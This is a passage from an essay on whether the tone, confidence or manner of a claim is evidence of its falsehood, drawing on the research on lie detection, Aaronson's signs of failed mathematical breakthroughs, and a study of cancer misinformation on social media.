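| Careless publisher, loaded | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| Careless publisher, neutral | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Both publishers, loaded | 36 | 44 | 45% |
| Both publishers, neutral | 24 | 96 | 20% |

Someone who sees the claims without the publishers' names has reason to treat loaded wording as a warning. Loaded claims are false 45 per cent of the time and neutral ones 20 per cent, which gives loaded wording a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of falsehood. Loaded wording is evidence here only because it indicates who published the claim, since 70 of the 80 loaded claims come from the careless publisher. A reader who can see the name learns nothing more from the tone, because each publisher's loaded and neutral claims are false at the same rate.

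Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, introduced the term for this in the 1950s: the publisher *screens off* the tone from the truth. Formally, for every publisher and every kind of wording,

P(false | wording, publisher) = P(false | publisher)

where the vertical bar means "given". Put another way, wording and truth are conditionally independent given the publisher. Within each publisher, the share of claims that are both loaded and false equals the share that are loaded times the share that are false. For the careless publisher that is 70 per cent of 50 per cent, or 35 per cent, as in the table. Across both publishers, the product is 40 per cent of 30 per cent, or 12 per cent, but 18 per cent of claims are both loaded and false. The extra 6 points come from lumping the two publishers together.

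Tone is therefore most useful when a reader knows least about the source. Suppose a site is equally likely to be either publisher. Loaded headlines are seven times as common at the careless one, so after a reader sees two of them, the odds are 49 to 1 that the site is careless. A third headline is then about 50 per cent likely to be false if it is loaded and 48 per cent if it is neutral. The gap would have been 25 points if the reader had seen no earlier headlines, so the third headline's tone adds very little to what the reader learned from the first two.

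The example also shows how labelling claims by publisher, as McLoughlin and colleagues did in their observational studies, can exaggerate the link between tone and falsehood. If everything from the careless publisher counted as misinformation, loaded wording would appear in 70 per cent of misinformation and 10 per cent of trustworthy news, a ratio of 7. That is nearly four times the real figure for individual claims. McLoughlin and colleagues confirmed that fact-checkers rate more stories from the poor sources as false, but that doesn't mean a source's more outrageous stories are less accurate than its duller ones. Labelling each article separately helps less than one might expect if nearly all the false ones come from partisan publishers, as they do in a news corpus that Martin Potthast and colleagues assembled.

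### When some information survives

Knowing the publisher screens off the wording only if each publisher uses loaded words equally often in true and false claims. Suppose the careless publisher's reporters use stronger words when they have less evidence for a story. The publisher still issues 50 false claims and 70 loaded ones, but 42 of the loaded claims are now false and 28 true. Its loaded claims are false 60 per cent of the time and its neutral ones 27 per cent. The wording is then still evidence once we know the publisher, but weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 within the careless publisher compared with 2.7 across both.

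The surviving information can even point the other way. Suppose the careful publisher has an editor who allows loaded words only after a second reporter has confirmed the story, so all 10 of its loaded claims are true and its 10 errors are all in neutral prose. The careless publisher behaves as in the original table. Across both publishers, 44 per cent of loaded claims are still false, against 21 per cent of neutral ones. A reader who applies that overall pattern to the careful publisher will distrust its loaded claims, even though they are all true.

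So the useful comparison is between loaded and neutral claims from the same source, preferably on the same subject. Readers rarely have counts of how often each kind proves true. But someone who has followed a newspaper for years may have a fair idea whether its "shock" stories turn out to be true, so its tone can be informative to them in a way that no general rule about tabloids would be.

### When a reader can check the argument

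A publisher's name can screen off tone, and a good argument can screen off both. Yudkowsky illustrates screening off with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 per cent. Once you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent whether or not it is night, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

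He applies this to experts. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts believe the claims because they see those arguments. An expert's belief is evidence of the truth because it suggests that good arguments exist. If a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a claim about rocks without supporting it, a listener should trust the geologist more. If both then give equally good technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist has at most a slight advantage.

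Tone should likewise add nothing once a reader has checked the evidence. A passenger who has read the council's minutes learns nothing more about the fare rise from the word "shameless", and a correct proof in furious capital letters is still correct. But Yudkowsky assumes a listener who can follow the technical arguments, and says that otherwise they are "just impressive noises". A reader who can't check an argument, however long it is, has to rely on who is speaking and how.

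Most readers can check claims only partly, and partial checking removes some of the evidence that tone provides. In the earlier example of two publishers with their names hidden, suppose a reader has a test that catches 80 per cent of false claims and never rejects a true one. Of the claims that pass, 14 per cent of the loaded ones and 5 per cent of the neutral ones are false. The test shrinks the gap from 25 percentage points to 9, and a perfect test would close it.

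Yudkowsky admits that authority always carries some weight, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present a full technical case to a competent audience, and that published arguments are often a small part of what convinced their author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally rely too much on authority when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. A commenter in 2024 thought it had become common to rely on authority too little, because popular cranks debate better than most experts and their audiences think they understand more than they do.

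*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* argues that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones are wise not to take every clever argument seriously, and that taking ideas seriously is probably disastrous for anyone who isn't very smart. For readers who can't judge an argument, the source's record is better evidence than the argument itself, and tone may be some evidence if the source has no record.

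### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader who knows that a publisher is careless, and then marks its claim down again for sounding careless, counts the same fact twice. In the original example, a claim from the careless publisher has a 50 per cent chance of being false. If the reader multiplies the odds by 1.9, the overall ratio for loaded wording, the chance rises to 66 per cent, but the table gives 50. Neutral wording causes the reverse error. Its overall ratio is about 0.58, which would lower the chance to 37 per cent, so the reader would trust the careless publisher's neutral claims too much.

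Readers can easily count the same evidence twice, because a publisher's poor reputation and a story's loaded headline feel like separate reasons to doubt the story. A reader may also have judged the publisher careless because of its headlines, in which case its reputation already reflects its tone. Citing the headline as well then adds nothing, unless the publisher's loaded stories are less accurate than its others.

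Several features of one text can overlap in the same way. Suppose capital letters, insults and exclamation marks each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a post being false. If they occurred independently, a post with all three would have a ratio of 27. If they always appear together because the writer is angry, the combined ratio is still 3. For a reader who starts with a 10 per cent chance that the post is false, that chance rises to 75 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

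### What to believe and what to read

Many people sort claims by how they are written because they have too much to read, not because they are trying to decide which claims are true. In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a preprint that claimed a fast solution to the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. He replied that if he read all such papers he would have time for nothing else. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), Aaronson asks how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading.

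Some of Aaronson's signs concern manner: the paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics, spends pages on textbook material, or is effusive about deep philosophical implications. Others concern the mathematics: the method would also prove something false, it conflicts with a known impossibility result, or the techniques are too weak for the problem. He calls the last of these the slipperiest sign but often the decisive one. Another sign is a shift from "we show" at the start of a paper to "seems to work" at the end, which looks like a change of tone but replaces the claim with a weaker one.

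Aaronson estimates that the TeX test alone catches at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we would also need the share of correct breakthroughs that aren't written in TeX. He gives two examples of these, the work of the quantum computing pioneers David Deutsch and Lov Grover, and the first commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. People also disagree about how to apply the deeper signs. Another commenter said that a celebrated and correct 2002 proof, which gave a fast test for prime numbers, fails three of them. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in the proof when he first read it, but a reader who couldn't recognise that idea would have had to rely on the typesetting.

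*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), written after failed claims about two other famous problems, describes such tests as suitable for "an initial screen". Aaronson likewise says that a paper that fails some of the tests may be right, and one that passes them all may be wrong. The screen is unnecessary when a computer can check a proof step by step, because that check doesn't depend on the prose. Such proofs are far more common than they were in 2008, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

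The mathematical physicist John Baez's joke scoring system for revolutionary physics was already circulating on computer bulletin boards when NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) reprinted it, remarking that such theories are "surprisingly similar in style". The 1998 version, Baez's *The Crackpot Index*, gives 5 points for each word in capitals and 40 for comparing yourself to Galileo. The highest score, 50, is for having no testable predictions, which is a defect of the theory rather than its tone. The system resembles Bayes' rule in logarithms, with a starting credit of minus 5 in place of a base rate and points in place of likelihood ratios. It also has the overlap problem, because people who compare themselves to Galileo probably also complain of a conspiracy, which adds another 40 points. Baez didn't derive the points from counts, so a total isn't a probability.

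In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell adapted the system for a mailing list about prime numbers. His version subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a related area, which adds evidence about the source. He says it is usually best not to answer a crackpot, and that anyone who does should be gentle and respectful.

A paper needs a much lower chance of being right to be worth reading than to be worth believing. Reading it is worthwhile if that chance, multiplied by what the paper would be worth if right, exceeds the value of the time it takes. Suppose 1,000 manuscripts claim to solve famous problems, 5 of them are right, and filtering by tone removes 95 per cent of the wrong ones and one of the right ones. That leaves 54 papers, 4 of them right, so a mathematician reads about 14 papers for each correct one instead of 200. But the filter makes little difference to what to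 believe. A paper that passes is still 93 per cent likely to be wrong. A paper that fails was already 99.5 per cent likely to be wrong, and its style raises that only to 99.9 per cent.

The filter discards one correct paper in five unread. How much that matters depends on how many readers use the same filter. If ten experts each have a one in five chance of discarding a correct paper, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten discard it is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same sign, the chance stays at one in five. For example, all ten may reject a paper because its author didn't use TeX. A second reader who looks for different signs therefore recovers more correct papers than one who is merely stricter.

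Mathematicians can tolerate some losses of this kind, because a correct proof will still be correct next year. Elsewhere the missed claims may be the urgent ones, especially when real events distress the people reporting them. Suppose a council gets 200 complaints about its buses, half of them angry, and 40 report something dangerous, such as failing brakes. If danger makes people angry, perhaps 30 of those 40 are among the angry complaints. A clerk who reads only the polite ones would halve the work but miss three quarters of the reports of danger. The clerk could still use tone to decide what to read first, starting with the angry complaints.

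## Does a speaker's manner reveal a lie?

Most people think that lying shows in a speaker's manner. An international team led by the American psychologist Charles Bond surveyed 4,840 people in 75 countries. When asked how they can tell that someone is lying, 64 per cent said that liars avoid eye contact and 28 per cent said that liars are nervous. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned knowing that the speaker had a motive to lie.

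In *Deception detection research*, the philosopher Peter Graham describes a folk theory of lying, in which lying makes people feel guilty and afraid, these feelings show in their behaviour, and listeners detect the lie by noticing the signs. Graham finds the same theory in several modern philosophers and in Hume's distrust of witnesses who hesitate or protest too much.

Honest people sometimes say false things, and their manner cannot reveal a mistake they don't know they are making. So even a perfect lie detector would catch only some false claims.

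### Why a listener might have to keep watch

Suppose a stranger at the bus stop says that the number 14 has stopped running. Some philosophers, the anti-reductionists, think you may simply believe her unless you have a reason to doubt her. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker calls that rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks you need grounds for believing that this speaker, on this occasion, is both sincere and competent.

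Fricker thinks listeners must monitor a speaker closely enough to notice and react to any signs of untrustworthiness, but they needn't investigate everyone in depth. Much of this monitoring is unconscious, and a listener may be able to say only "I didn't like the look of him". If she is monitoring the speaker and notices nothing wrong, she may assume he is sincere. She may also assume he is competent on everyday matters, such as what he had for breakfast, but on harder subjects she needs to know something about his abilities.

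Graham sets out the argument for monitoring as a chain of premises, roughly as follows.

1. Lying is common.
2. Liars know that they are breaking a rule.
3. They therefore feel guilty and fear discovery.
4. These feelings show in their behaviour.
5. Listeners can pick up the signs.
6. Listeners who didn't watch for the signs would fall for too many lies.

Three philosophers have used psychology against this argument. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) argues that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Shieber's *Against Credibility* (2012) argues that evidence on how speakers and listeners actually interact makes the monitoring requirement untenable. Graham reviews the experiments in the most detail.

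### How often people spot a lie

In a typical experiment, volunteers tell some truths and some lies, perhaps about a film they have just watched or a mock crime. Other people watch or listen to recordings of the statements, or read transcripts, and judge which are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing gets half the answers right on average.

Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 such studies, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time. Their accuracy varied little with whether they could see the speaker or only read the words, whether the speaker had prepared the lie, or whether they were students or police officers. In an earlier review covering 2,972 judges, DePaulo and colleagues found no correlation between the judges' confidence and their accuracy.

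Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, attributes people's small edge over chance at spotting lies to a few hopeless liars, who blush or burst out laughing. He compares the task to a true-or-false test on which you know a tenth of the answers and guess the rest, which would give a score of 55 per cent.

One objection is that students who lie because an experimenter told them to have nothing to fear. Levine designed an experiment to address this. Students played a trivia game for cash, each with a partner who was secretly working for Levine. When the experimenter was called away, the partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder and suggested looking. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it in a recorded interview, choosing to lie for money about something that could get them into trouble.

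Levine also asked students who hadn't cheated to record false confessions, and seven agreed. He then showed 27 of the recordings to 127 new people. They were right about 56 per cent of the honest denials and 53 per cent of the false denials. They were right about 95 per cent of the genuine confessions but only 12 per cent of the false confessions, because they believed almost every confession. Believing confessions is sensible, since people seldom confess to things they haven't done, but it has little to do with the speaker's manner.

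### Weak cues

The judges may be looking for the wrong signs. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues combined studies of 158 possible cues and found that eye contact, the sign people around the world most often cite, was unrelated to lying. After reviewing four meta-analyses of cues, Levine thought that two might be real. Liars' pupils may dilate slightly more, based on four studies, and their voices may be slightly higher, based on twelve studies with inconsistent results. Levine compares using such cues to guessing people's sex from their height. Men are taller on average, but the taller of two people may be a woman, and the cues to lying are much weaker than height is as a cue to sex.

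Even the weak cues may be exaggerated. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small studies and selective publication can inflate the apparent size of a cue, or make one appear where none exists. Suppose lying raises some measure by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for the spread between people. In a study comparing 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, the difference will be statistically significant only if it exceeds about six tenths of a standard deviation. If journals print only the significant results, every published figure will be at least six times too large. Luke concluded that the existing research can't show whether any given cue is real.

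What liars say may reveal more than how they say it. The psychologist Aldert Vrij reports that liars tend to include fewer details. *The use-the-best-heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged statements, transcripts and interviews. Those who used any cue they liked did no better than chance, while those told to go only by how detailed the account was could consistently tell lies from truths. A more detailed account asserts more, so detail is part of a claim's content. The result therefore supports paying attention to what a story says, but not judging it by its tone.

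Nervousness is also an unreliable sign of lying because honest people who fear they won't be believed look nervous too. In Shakespeare's play, Othello takes the innocent Desdemona's distress as proof of her guilt. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

Levine also found that some people seem honest and others seem shifty whatever they are saying, and that judges largely agreed about who was who. The judges did very well when he picked recordings in which the honest-looking people were honest and the shifty-looking ones were lying, and very badly when he picked the reverse. On average, demeanour has little to do with honesty, even though people read it consistently.

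Who chooses to lie may weaken the link further. People who blush learn that they can't get away with lying, so they lie less, and a larger share of lies comes from people who look trustworthy. Selection removed a warning sign in the same way in the feed of shared claims, where loaded wording stopped predicting falsehood.

### What a poor detector adds to trust

Listeners' accuracy at telling lies from truths depends on how many of the statements are lies, and outside the laboratory far fewer than half may be. So an accuracy of 54 per cent doesn't mean that listeners end up with false beliefs about half the time.

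Michaelian uses a model by Hee Sun Park and Levine to calculate how often listeners judge honesty correctly from the share of statements that are honest, the share of honest statements listeners believe and the share of lies they detect. According to figures Michaelian takes from Levine's group, listeners believe 77.9 per cent of honest statements and 65.1 per cent of lies, so they will be right 56 per cent of the time in a laboratory where half the statements are lies.

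These figures also give likelihood ratios. People are about 1.2 times as likely to feel that a speaker is honest when the speaker is telling the truth as when the speaker is lying (77.9% against 65.1%). They are about 1.6 times as likely to feel that a speaker is lying when the speaker is lying as when the speaker is telling the truth (34.9% against 22.1%). Both feelings are weak evidence, and the table shows their effect at different base rates.

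| Statements that are honest | Honest, if the listener believes them | Lies, if the listener rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 75% | 78% | 34% |
| 90% | 92% | 15% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 1.6% |

A listener who trusts everybody would have beliefs as accurate as the first column shows. Watching the speaker's manner makes those beliefs more accurate by at most 4 points in these rows, and by less than 2 when 90 per cent of statements are honest. But the listener also rejects 22 per cent of honest statements. When 90 per cent of statements are honest, so are 85 per cent of the rejected ones.

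Levine and colleagues tested how the share of honest statements affects judges' accuracy. They recorded two students making six honest and six deceptive statements, then edited the recordings so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the statements were honest. The judges' accuracy rose with the share of honest statements, although they were no better at reading people.

It is uncertain how honest everyday speech is. DePaulo and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults keep a diary of their lies for a week. The students recorded about two lies a day, or one for every three social interactions, and the other adults recorded about one a day, or one for every five. Most of the lies were minor. People may have left some out, but a conversation contains many statements, so the share of statements that are lies must be much lower than these ratios. Later surveys found that a few people tell a great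 many lies and most tell hardly any, so the average is misleading. Knowing who is speaking may therefore help a listener more than watching how they speak.

### Fricker's answer

Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, replies that an ability's reliability depends on where people use it. If researchers tested eyesight in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors, people would make many mistakes, but this wouldn't show that eyesight is unreliable at home. A birdwatcher who can pick out robins in her own garden may fail on holiday, where another species looks almost the same.

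She imagines a teenager called Ella, whose friends rarely lie and are so embarrassed and clumsy when they do that she can tell. Then her family moves, and at her new school many pupils lie often and well. Ella's skill is the same, but it no longer works. An experiment with strangers on video might be more like the new school than the old one.

Fricker also points out that the experiments deliberately remove most of what listeners normally use. Outside the laboratory, a listener may know whether this sort of person usually tells the truth about this sort of thing, whether the speaker has lied before and whether the speaker has something to gain. The listener can also treat a statement with some doubt instead of fully believing or rejecting it.

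The first reply is weaker than the second. Grodniewicz notes in *Effective filtering* that if Ella's abilities are specific to her school, then each pupil's may be specific to the people they happen to meet, and no experiment could test the claim. The closest thing to a test is research on couples, friends, and parents and children. Several of these studies found that people detect lies less well in close relationships than among strangers. Others found that they do slightly better, but never with more than 65 per cent accuracy.

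Grodniewicz also doubts that listeners could learn to filter out lies as they hear them. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people who were rushed or distracted came to believe statements that the experimenters had labelled false. Later research suggests that people reject statements that obviously contradict what they know, such as "soft soap is edible", but accept plausible ones before they consider who made them. If so, doubts about the speaker can only prompt a listener to revise a belief she has already formed.

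The reply about background knowledge is harder to dismiss, and it fits the evidence on how people discover lies. Park and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had been told and how they found out. Of these, 32 per cent found out through another person, 18 per cent through physical evidence and 14 per cent through a confession. Only 2 per cent relied on the speaker's behaviour alone, and most of the rest combined several methods. Most students found out a day or more later. The students weren't a representative sample and may have forgotten many lies, but a small Spanish study of police officers and civilians had similar results. When asked in general terms, the Spanish participants still said that behaviour was the main way to detect lies.

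Graham accepts that motive, track record and plausibility are good reasons to believe or doubt someone, but he argues that they can't replace manner in Fricker's theory. The theory required evidence that is available in every conversation and doesn't itself depend on what other people have said. We often learn about track records and reputations from other people, and we may know neither when we talk to a stranger at a bus stop.

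### Deterrence and redundancy

Monitoring speakers could be worthwhile even if it rarely exposes a lie as it is told. Grodniewicz argues, following the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, that listeners catch just enough lies to make lying risky. Liars who are caught lose their reputation, so people lie less and everyone can be more trusting. On this account, even a listener who has never caught a liar benefits because others sometimes do.

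Grodniewicz's best evidence is an analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues of 429 experiments in 47 countries, with more than 44,000 participants. People privately rolled a die or did something similar, reported the result, and were paid more for higher numbers. They could lie safely, but gave up about three quarters of the money lying could have earned them. The researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

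If other people's suspicion deterred speakers from lying, we would expect speakers to want to appear honest, but the experiments don't show that suspicion is the cause. Grodniewicz admits that the evidence for deterrence is less robust than the evidence against people's ability to catch lies on the spot. Deterrence also doesn't have to come from watching people's manner, since a speaker who fears that a friend will reveal the truth next week has just as much reason not to lie. But Graham suggests that the folk theory might help despite being false, because people who think their faces will give them away may lie less.

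If deterrence works, it strengthens the next objection. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, argues that social norms already make most speakers honest. Someone who picks a marble blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones will usually get a red one. Similarly, a listener surrounded by honest people will usually form true beliefs without monitoring anyone. Herbert concludes that wherever monitoring is reliable, blind trust is too, so reliability can't be why knowledge requires monitoring.

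Monitoring might be better than trust without being necessary for knowledge. A defender of monitoring might say that we should use the most reliable method available, but Herbert answers that people can know the answer to a sum they did in their heads, even though calculators are more reliable.

That is less help to a listener deciding what to do than to a theory of knowledge. A used-car dealer's customers can't rely on how honest people are on average, because sellers of bad cars have a motive to lie. If a quarter of what dealers say is untrue, then by the table's figures, studying a dealer's face would raise the accuracy of a customer's beliefs only from 75 to 78 per cent, which isn't enough to make trusting the dealer safe. Having a mechanic look at the car would help far more.

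The evidence supports some of Fricker's premises better than others. It is still plausible that liars know they are breaking a rule, except when they tell white lies, which people often expect of each other. Guilt and fear probably accompany some serious lies, but the people who kept diaries reported only mild discomfort and rarely worried about being caught. The evidence suggests that, except in a few very bad liars, such feelings don't reliably show and listeners can't read them. Whether lying is common enough to make trust dangerous depends on the speaker and the subject. Fricker's argument still supports a duty to notice motives, contradictions and past lies, but most of that has nothing to do with tone. In a 2024 paper that Graham discusses, she still requires listeners to monitor a speaker's manner, but accepts that whether they can do it reliably is an empirical question. If they can't,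 she thinks, people may sometimes be too credulous.

### When confidence means something

Confidence helps make a speaker seem honest. It comes first on Levine's list of the traits that judges associate with sincerity, and uncertainty in voice and words is on the list for insincerity. But listeners can also use a speaker's confidence to judge how good the speaker thinks the evidence is, which they can't do with nervousness. A mechanic who says "it's definitely the clutch" is making a stronger claim than one who says "it could be the clutch", and should have better evidence for it.

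People tend to assume that confident speakers have better grounds for their claims, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, had people compare two financial advisers who forecast whether shares would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that matched how often the forecasts came true, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People preferred the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more.

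Whether confidence is a sign of accuracy depends on how much speakers lose by being confident and wrong. Suppose half of all advisers know their subject and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the others guess and are right half the time. An adviser gains 3 points by saying "I'm certain", because it attracts clients, and nothing by hedging. If nobody checks the results, every adviser will claim to be certain. A confident forecast is then 70 per cent likely to be right, the average for all advisers, so the confidence is no evidence of accuracy.

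Now suppose that clients check, and that an adviser who claims certainty and is wrong loses 10 points. By claiming certainty, the guessers can expect to gain 3 points and lose 5, so they do better to hedge. The knowledgeable advisers can expect to gain 3 and lose 1, so they still claim certainty. Confident forecasts are now right 90 per cent of the time and hedged ones 50 per cent. This works only if the penalty is between 6 and 30 points, because the guessers would still bluff if it were lower and the knowledgeable advisers would hedge too if it were higher.

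Listeners penalize misplaced confidence when they learn of a mistake. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found something similar with advisers. Confidence made advisers more persuasive when listeners knew nothing of their accuracy, but it reduced their credibility once listeners learned that it was unwarranted.

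An audience can make confidence informative only if it finds out who was wrong and remembers, which often doesn't happen. Grodniewicz mentions the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, which suggests that the most vocal and popular ones are often unreliable and that people rarely check their predictions. A weather forecaster's "90 per cent" deserves more weight than a pundit's "no doubt whatever", because people will know the next day whether it rained.

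### Comparing speakers with themselves

The American philosopher Sanford Goldberg imagines a speaker, Ralph, about half of whose claims about the New York Yankees are false. Ralph speaks confidently when he is right, but hesitates and can't look you in the eye when he is wrong. Mary has noticed the difference and believes him only when he sounds sure. Graham cites this as another example of the folk theory, since Goldberg supposes that the same signs mark unreliable testimony in other speakers. But Mary only needs the pattern to hold for Ralph.

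Donald Trump used different kinds of words in his correct and incorrect tweets, according to *A Personal Model of Trumpery* (Van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues, 2022). The study used the *Washington Post*'s fact-checks to sort 469 tweets from his first term as president into the two groups. A statistical model based on the differences in wording classified 73 per cent of these tweets correctly, and 74 per cent of 484 further tweets not used to build the model. It also did 5 percentage points better than models that other researchers had built from many people's language.

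These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54 per cent for human judges, because if most of the tweets were correct, a program that called them all correct would also score well above half. A fact-check also doesn't show that someone lied. The researchers inferred from the differences in wording that the false tweets were not random mistakes, but the president may also have been wrong more often about some subjects than others, and different subjects call for different words. Either way, a reader could have used the wording to judge which tweets to doubt.

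Comparing a speaker with their own past works better than comparing them with other people, because people usually differ from one another much more than lying changes any one of them. In an invented example, lying raises everyone's voice pitch by 10 hertz, each person's pitch varies from one statement to the next with a standard deviation of 10 hertz, and people's usual pitches differ with a standard deviation of 30 hertz. A listener judging strangers can't tell whether a high voice belongs to a liar or to someone who always speaks that way. If half the statements are lies, that listener can be right at most about 56 per cent of the time using pitch alone. A listener who knows each speaker's usual pitch can be right about 69 per cent of the time.

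A listener who knows the speaker can detect a signal in their manner that a stranger would miss. The opposite happened with the careful and careless publishers, where the wording gave a reader no further evidence once they knew the publisher's name.

Friends and partners are poor at spotting each other's lies. They know how the other person usually talks, but seldom learn which statements were lies. In DePaulo's diary study, only about a fifth of the lies were discovered during the week. A wife may know that her husband sometimes sounds strained but never find out whether it means he is lying or tired. Fricker cites an experiment in which Miron Zuckerman and colleagues told judges after each guess whether it was right, and the judges got better at detecting the particular speaker's lies.

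## How well tone separates true from false in news and posts

Researchers who study written claims have feedback that friends and partners lack, because someone has already checked many of the claims. They can count how often a kind of wording appears in true and false claims and calculate its likelihood ratio, though the ratio depends on which true claims they count.

The post "Vitamin B17 has definitely prevented my cancer from spreading" belongs to many groups, including posts about health, posts about vitamin B17, posts by cancer patients and posts by this particular account. "Definitely" may be a warning sign in one of these groups and uninformative in another. A reference class is the group within which someone counts a cue's frequencies. The reference class problem is that every claim belongs to many such groups, which can give different probabilities for the same claim. Reichenbach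 advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but usually nobody has collected statistics for the narrowest classes.

### One set of false posts, two comparisons

The B17 post is a paraphrased example from *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* (Fridman, Boyles and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched X for posts about unproven cancer therapies such as alkaline diets, herbal remedies and B17, and kept 45,791. They labelled 13,046 of these, or 28 per cent, as misinformation because they promoted an unproven therapy as a way to treat or prevent cancer. The other 32,745 mentioned the same therapies without doing so. For example, some debunked them, and others said that acupuncture eased patients' anxiety. The researchers also collected 6,782 posts about cancer treatment from the accounts of cancer centres.

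They could therefore compare the same false posts with two groups. The table shows the share of posts in each group that have a given feature, and the likelihood ratios calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Feature of the post | Misinformation | Other posts on the same therapies | Cancer centres' posts | Ratio against other posts | Ratio against cancer centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty words ("definitely") | 12% | 9% | 3% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
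| Absolute words ("never", "all") | 21% | 22% | 9% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Tentative words | 32% | 34% | 27% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| A number in digits | 49% | 44% | 37% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No link | 47% | 40% | 3% | 1.2 | 14 |

Certainty words look like a strong warning sign when the comparison is with the cancer centres, with a ratio of nearly 4, but the ratio is 1.3 when the comparison is with other people discussing the same therapies. Absolute words more than double the odds of misinformation in one comparison and slightly lower them in the other.

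A post about these therapies has a 28 per cent chance of being misinformation. If it contains a certainty word, the chance rises to 34 per cent, since 1,579 of the 4,623 posts with such words were misinformation. If the sample contained only the false posts and the cancer centres' posts, the chance would be 66 per cent for a post overall and 88 per cent for one with a certainty word.

The higher figure is right for a reader who knows that a post is either misinformation or from a cancer centre, but that reader could check the account name instead of judging by tone. Pooling all three groups gives a ratio of about 1.5, because the cancer centres' posts are a small part of the total.

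Much of the contrast with cancer centres' posts reflects the difference between a press office and the public. Almost every post from a cancer centre has a link, so a missing link mainly shows that the post isn't from a cancer centre. Fridman and colleagues recognised this problem and left out features such as swearing and first-person pronouns, which obviously separate hospitals from private individuals. They also argue that the comparison reflects more than the difference between doctors and the public, because professional guidelines encourage doctors to use numbers and assertive language, yet these features weren't more common in the cancer centres' posts. The argument is fair, but the small ratios among posts on the same therapies suggest that little of the difference has to do with truth.

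The researchers also trained a statistical model to classify posts using 17 such features. It was right 60 per cent of the time when separating misinformation from other posts on the same therapies, and 77 per cent when separating it from cancer centres' posts. They then tested a shortlist of seven features that differed in the same direction in both comparisons. With only those features, accuracy was 73 per cent against the cancer centres' posts and 50 per cent, no better than chance, against the other posts. Labelling every post about the therapies harmless would be right for 72 per cent of the posts as collected, but would catch no misinformation.

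Emotion was not on the shortlist. A program rated each post as positive, negative or neutral, and agreed with human ratings 83 per cent of the time. A positive tone was associated with misinformation among posts on the same therapies, but with its absence in the comparison with cancer centres. Swearing was associated with misinformation in the comparison with cancer centres, presumably because hospitals don't swear in their posts, but with its absence among posts on the same therapies. Fridman and colleagues suggest that people who write about cancer express much the same feelings whether or not what they say is accurate, or that the program was poor at detecting emotion in this setting.

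### Errors in the labels

The ratio of 1.3 is uncertain because the researchers couldn't read all 45,791 posts. Two of them labelled 1,064 by hand, with an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and settled their disagreements in meetings. A language model trained on those posts labelled the rest. One of the researchers then labelled 960 of the model's posts without first seeing its labels, and found that the model was right on 83 per cent of them.

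Random labelling errors make two groups look more alike than they are. The reported error rates imply that the model caught 82 per cent of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the other posts. If its errors were unrelated to certainty words, only about 21 per cent of the posts were really misinformation, and certainty words were about 1.6 times as common in misinformation as in other posts. A certainty word would then raise the chance that a post is misinformation from 21 to 30 per cent, which is far from showing that the post is false.

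The labels also had an effect in the opposite direction, because the researchers counted ambiguous posts as harmless. When a patient with pancreatic cancer wrote that holistic practices had "made all the difference", they put the post in the comparison group because it didn't say what the difference was. So a firm claim that a diet cures cancer counts as misinformation, but a vague hint that it does may not. Some of the link between certainty and misinformation comes from how the researchers defined misinformation. Their definition is reasonable, since a vague post asserts less, but it means that the word "definitely" partly reflects a post's content, not only its tone.

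The researchers advise people to be careful with posts that offer unwavering assurances or specific numbers without a source. The advice is a sensible prompt to look something up, but it gives an advantage of about six percentage points in deciding what to believe about B17.

### A different answer about emotion

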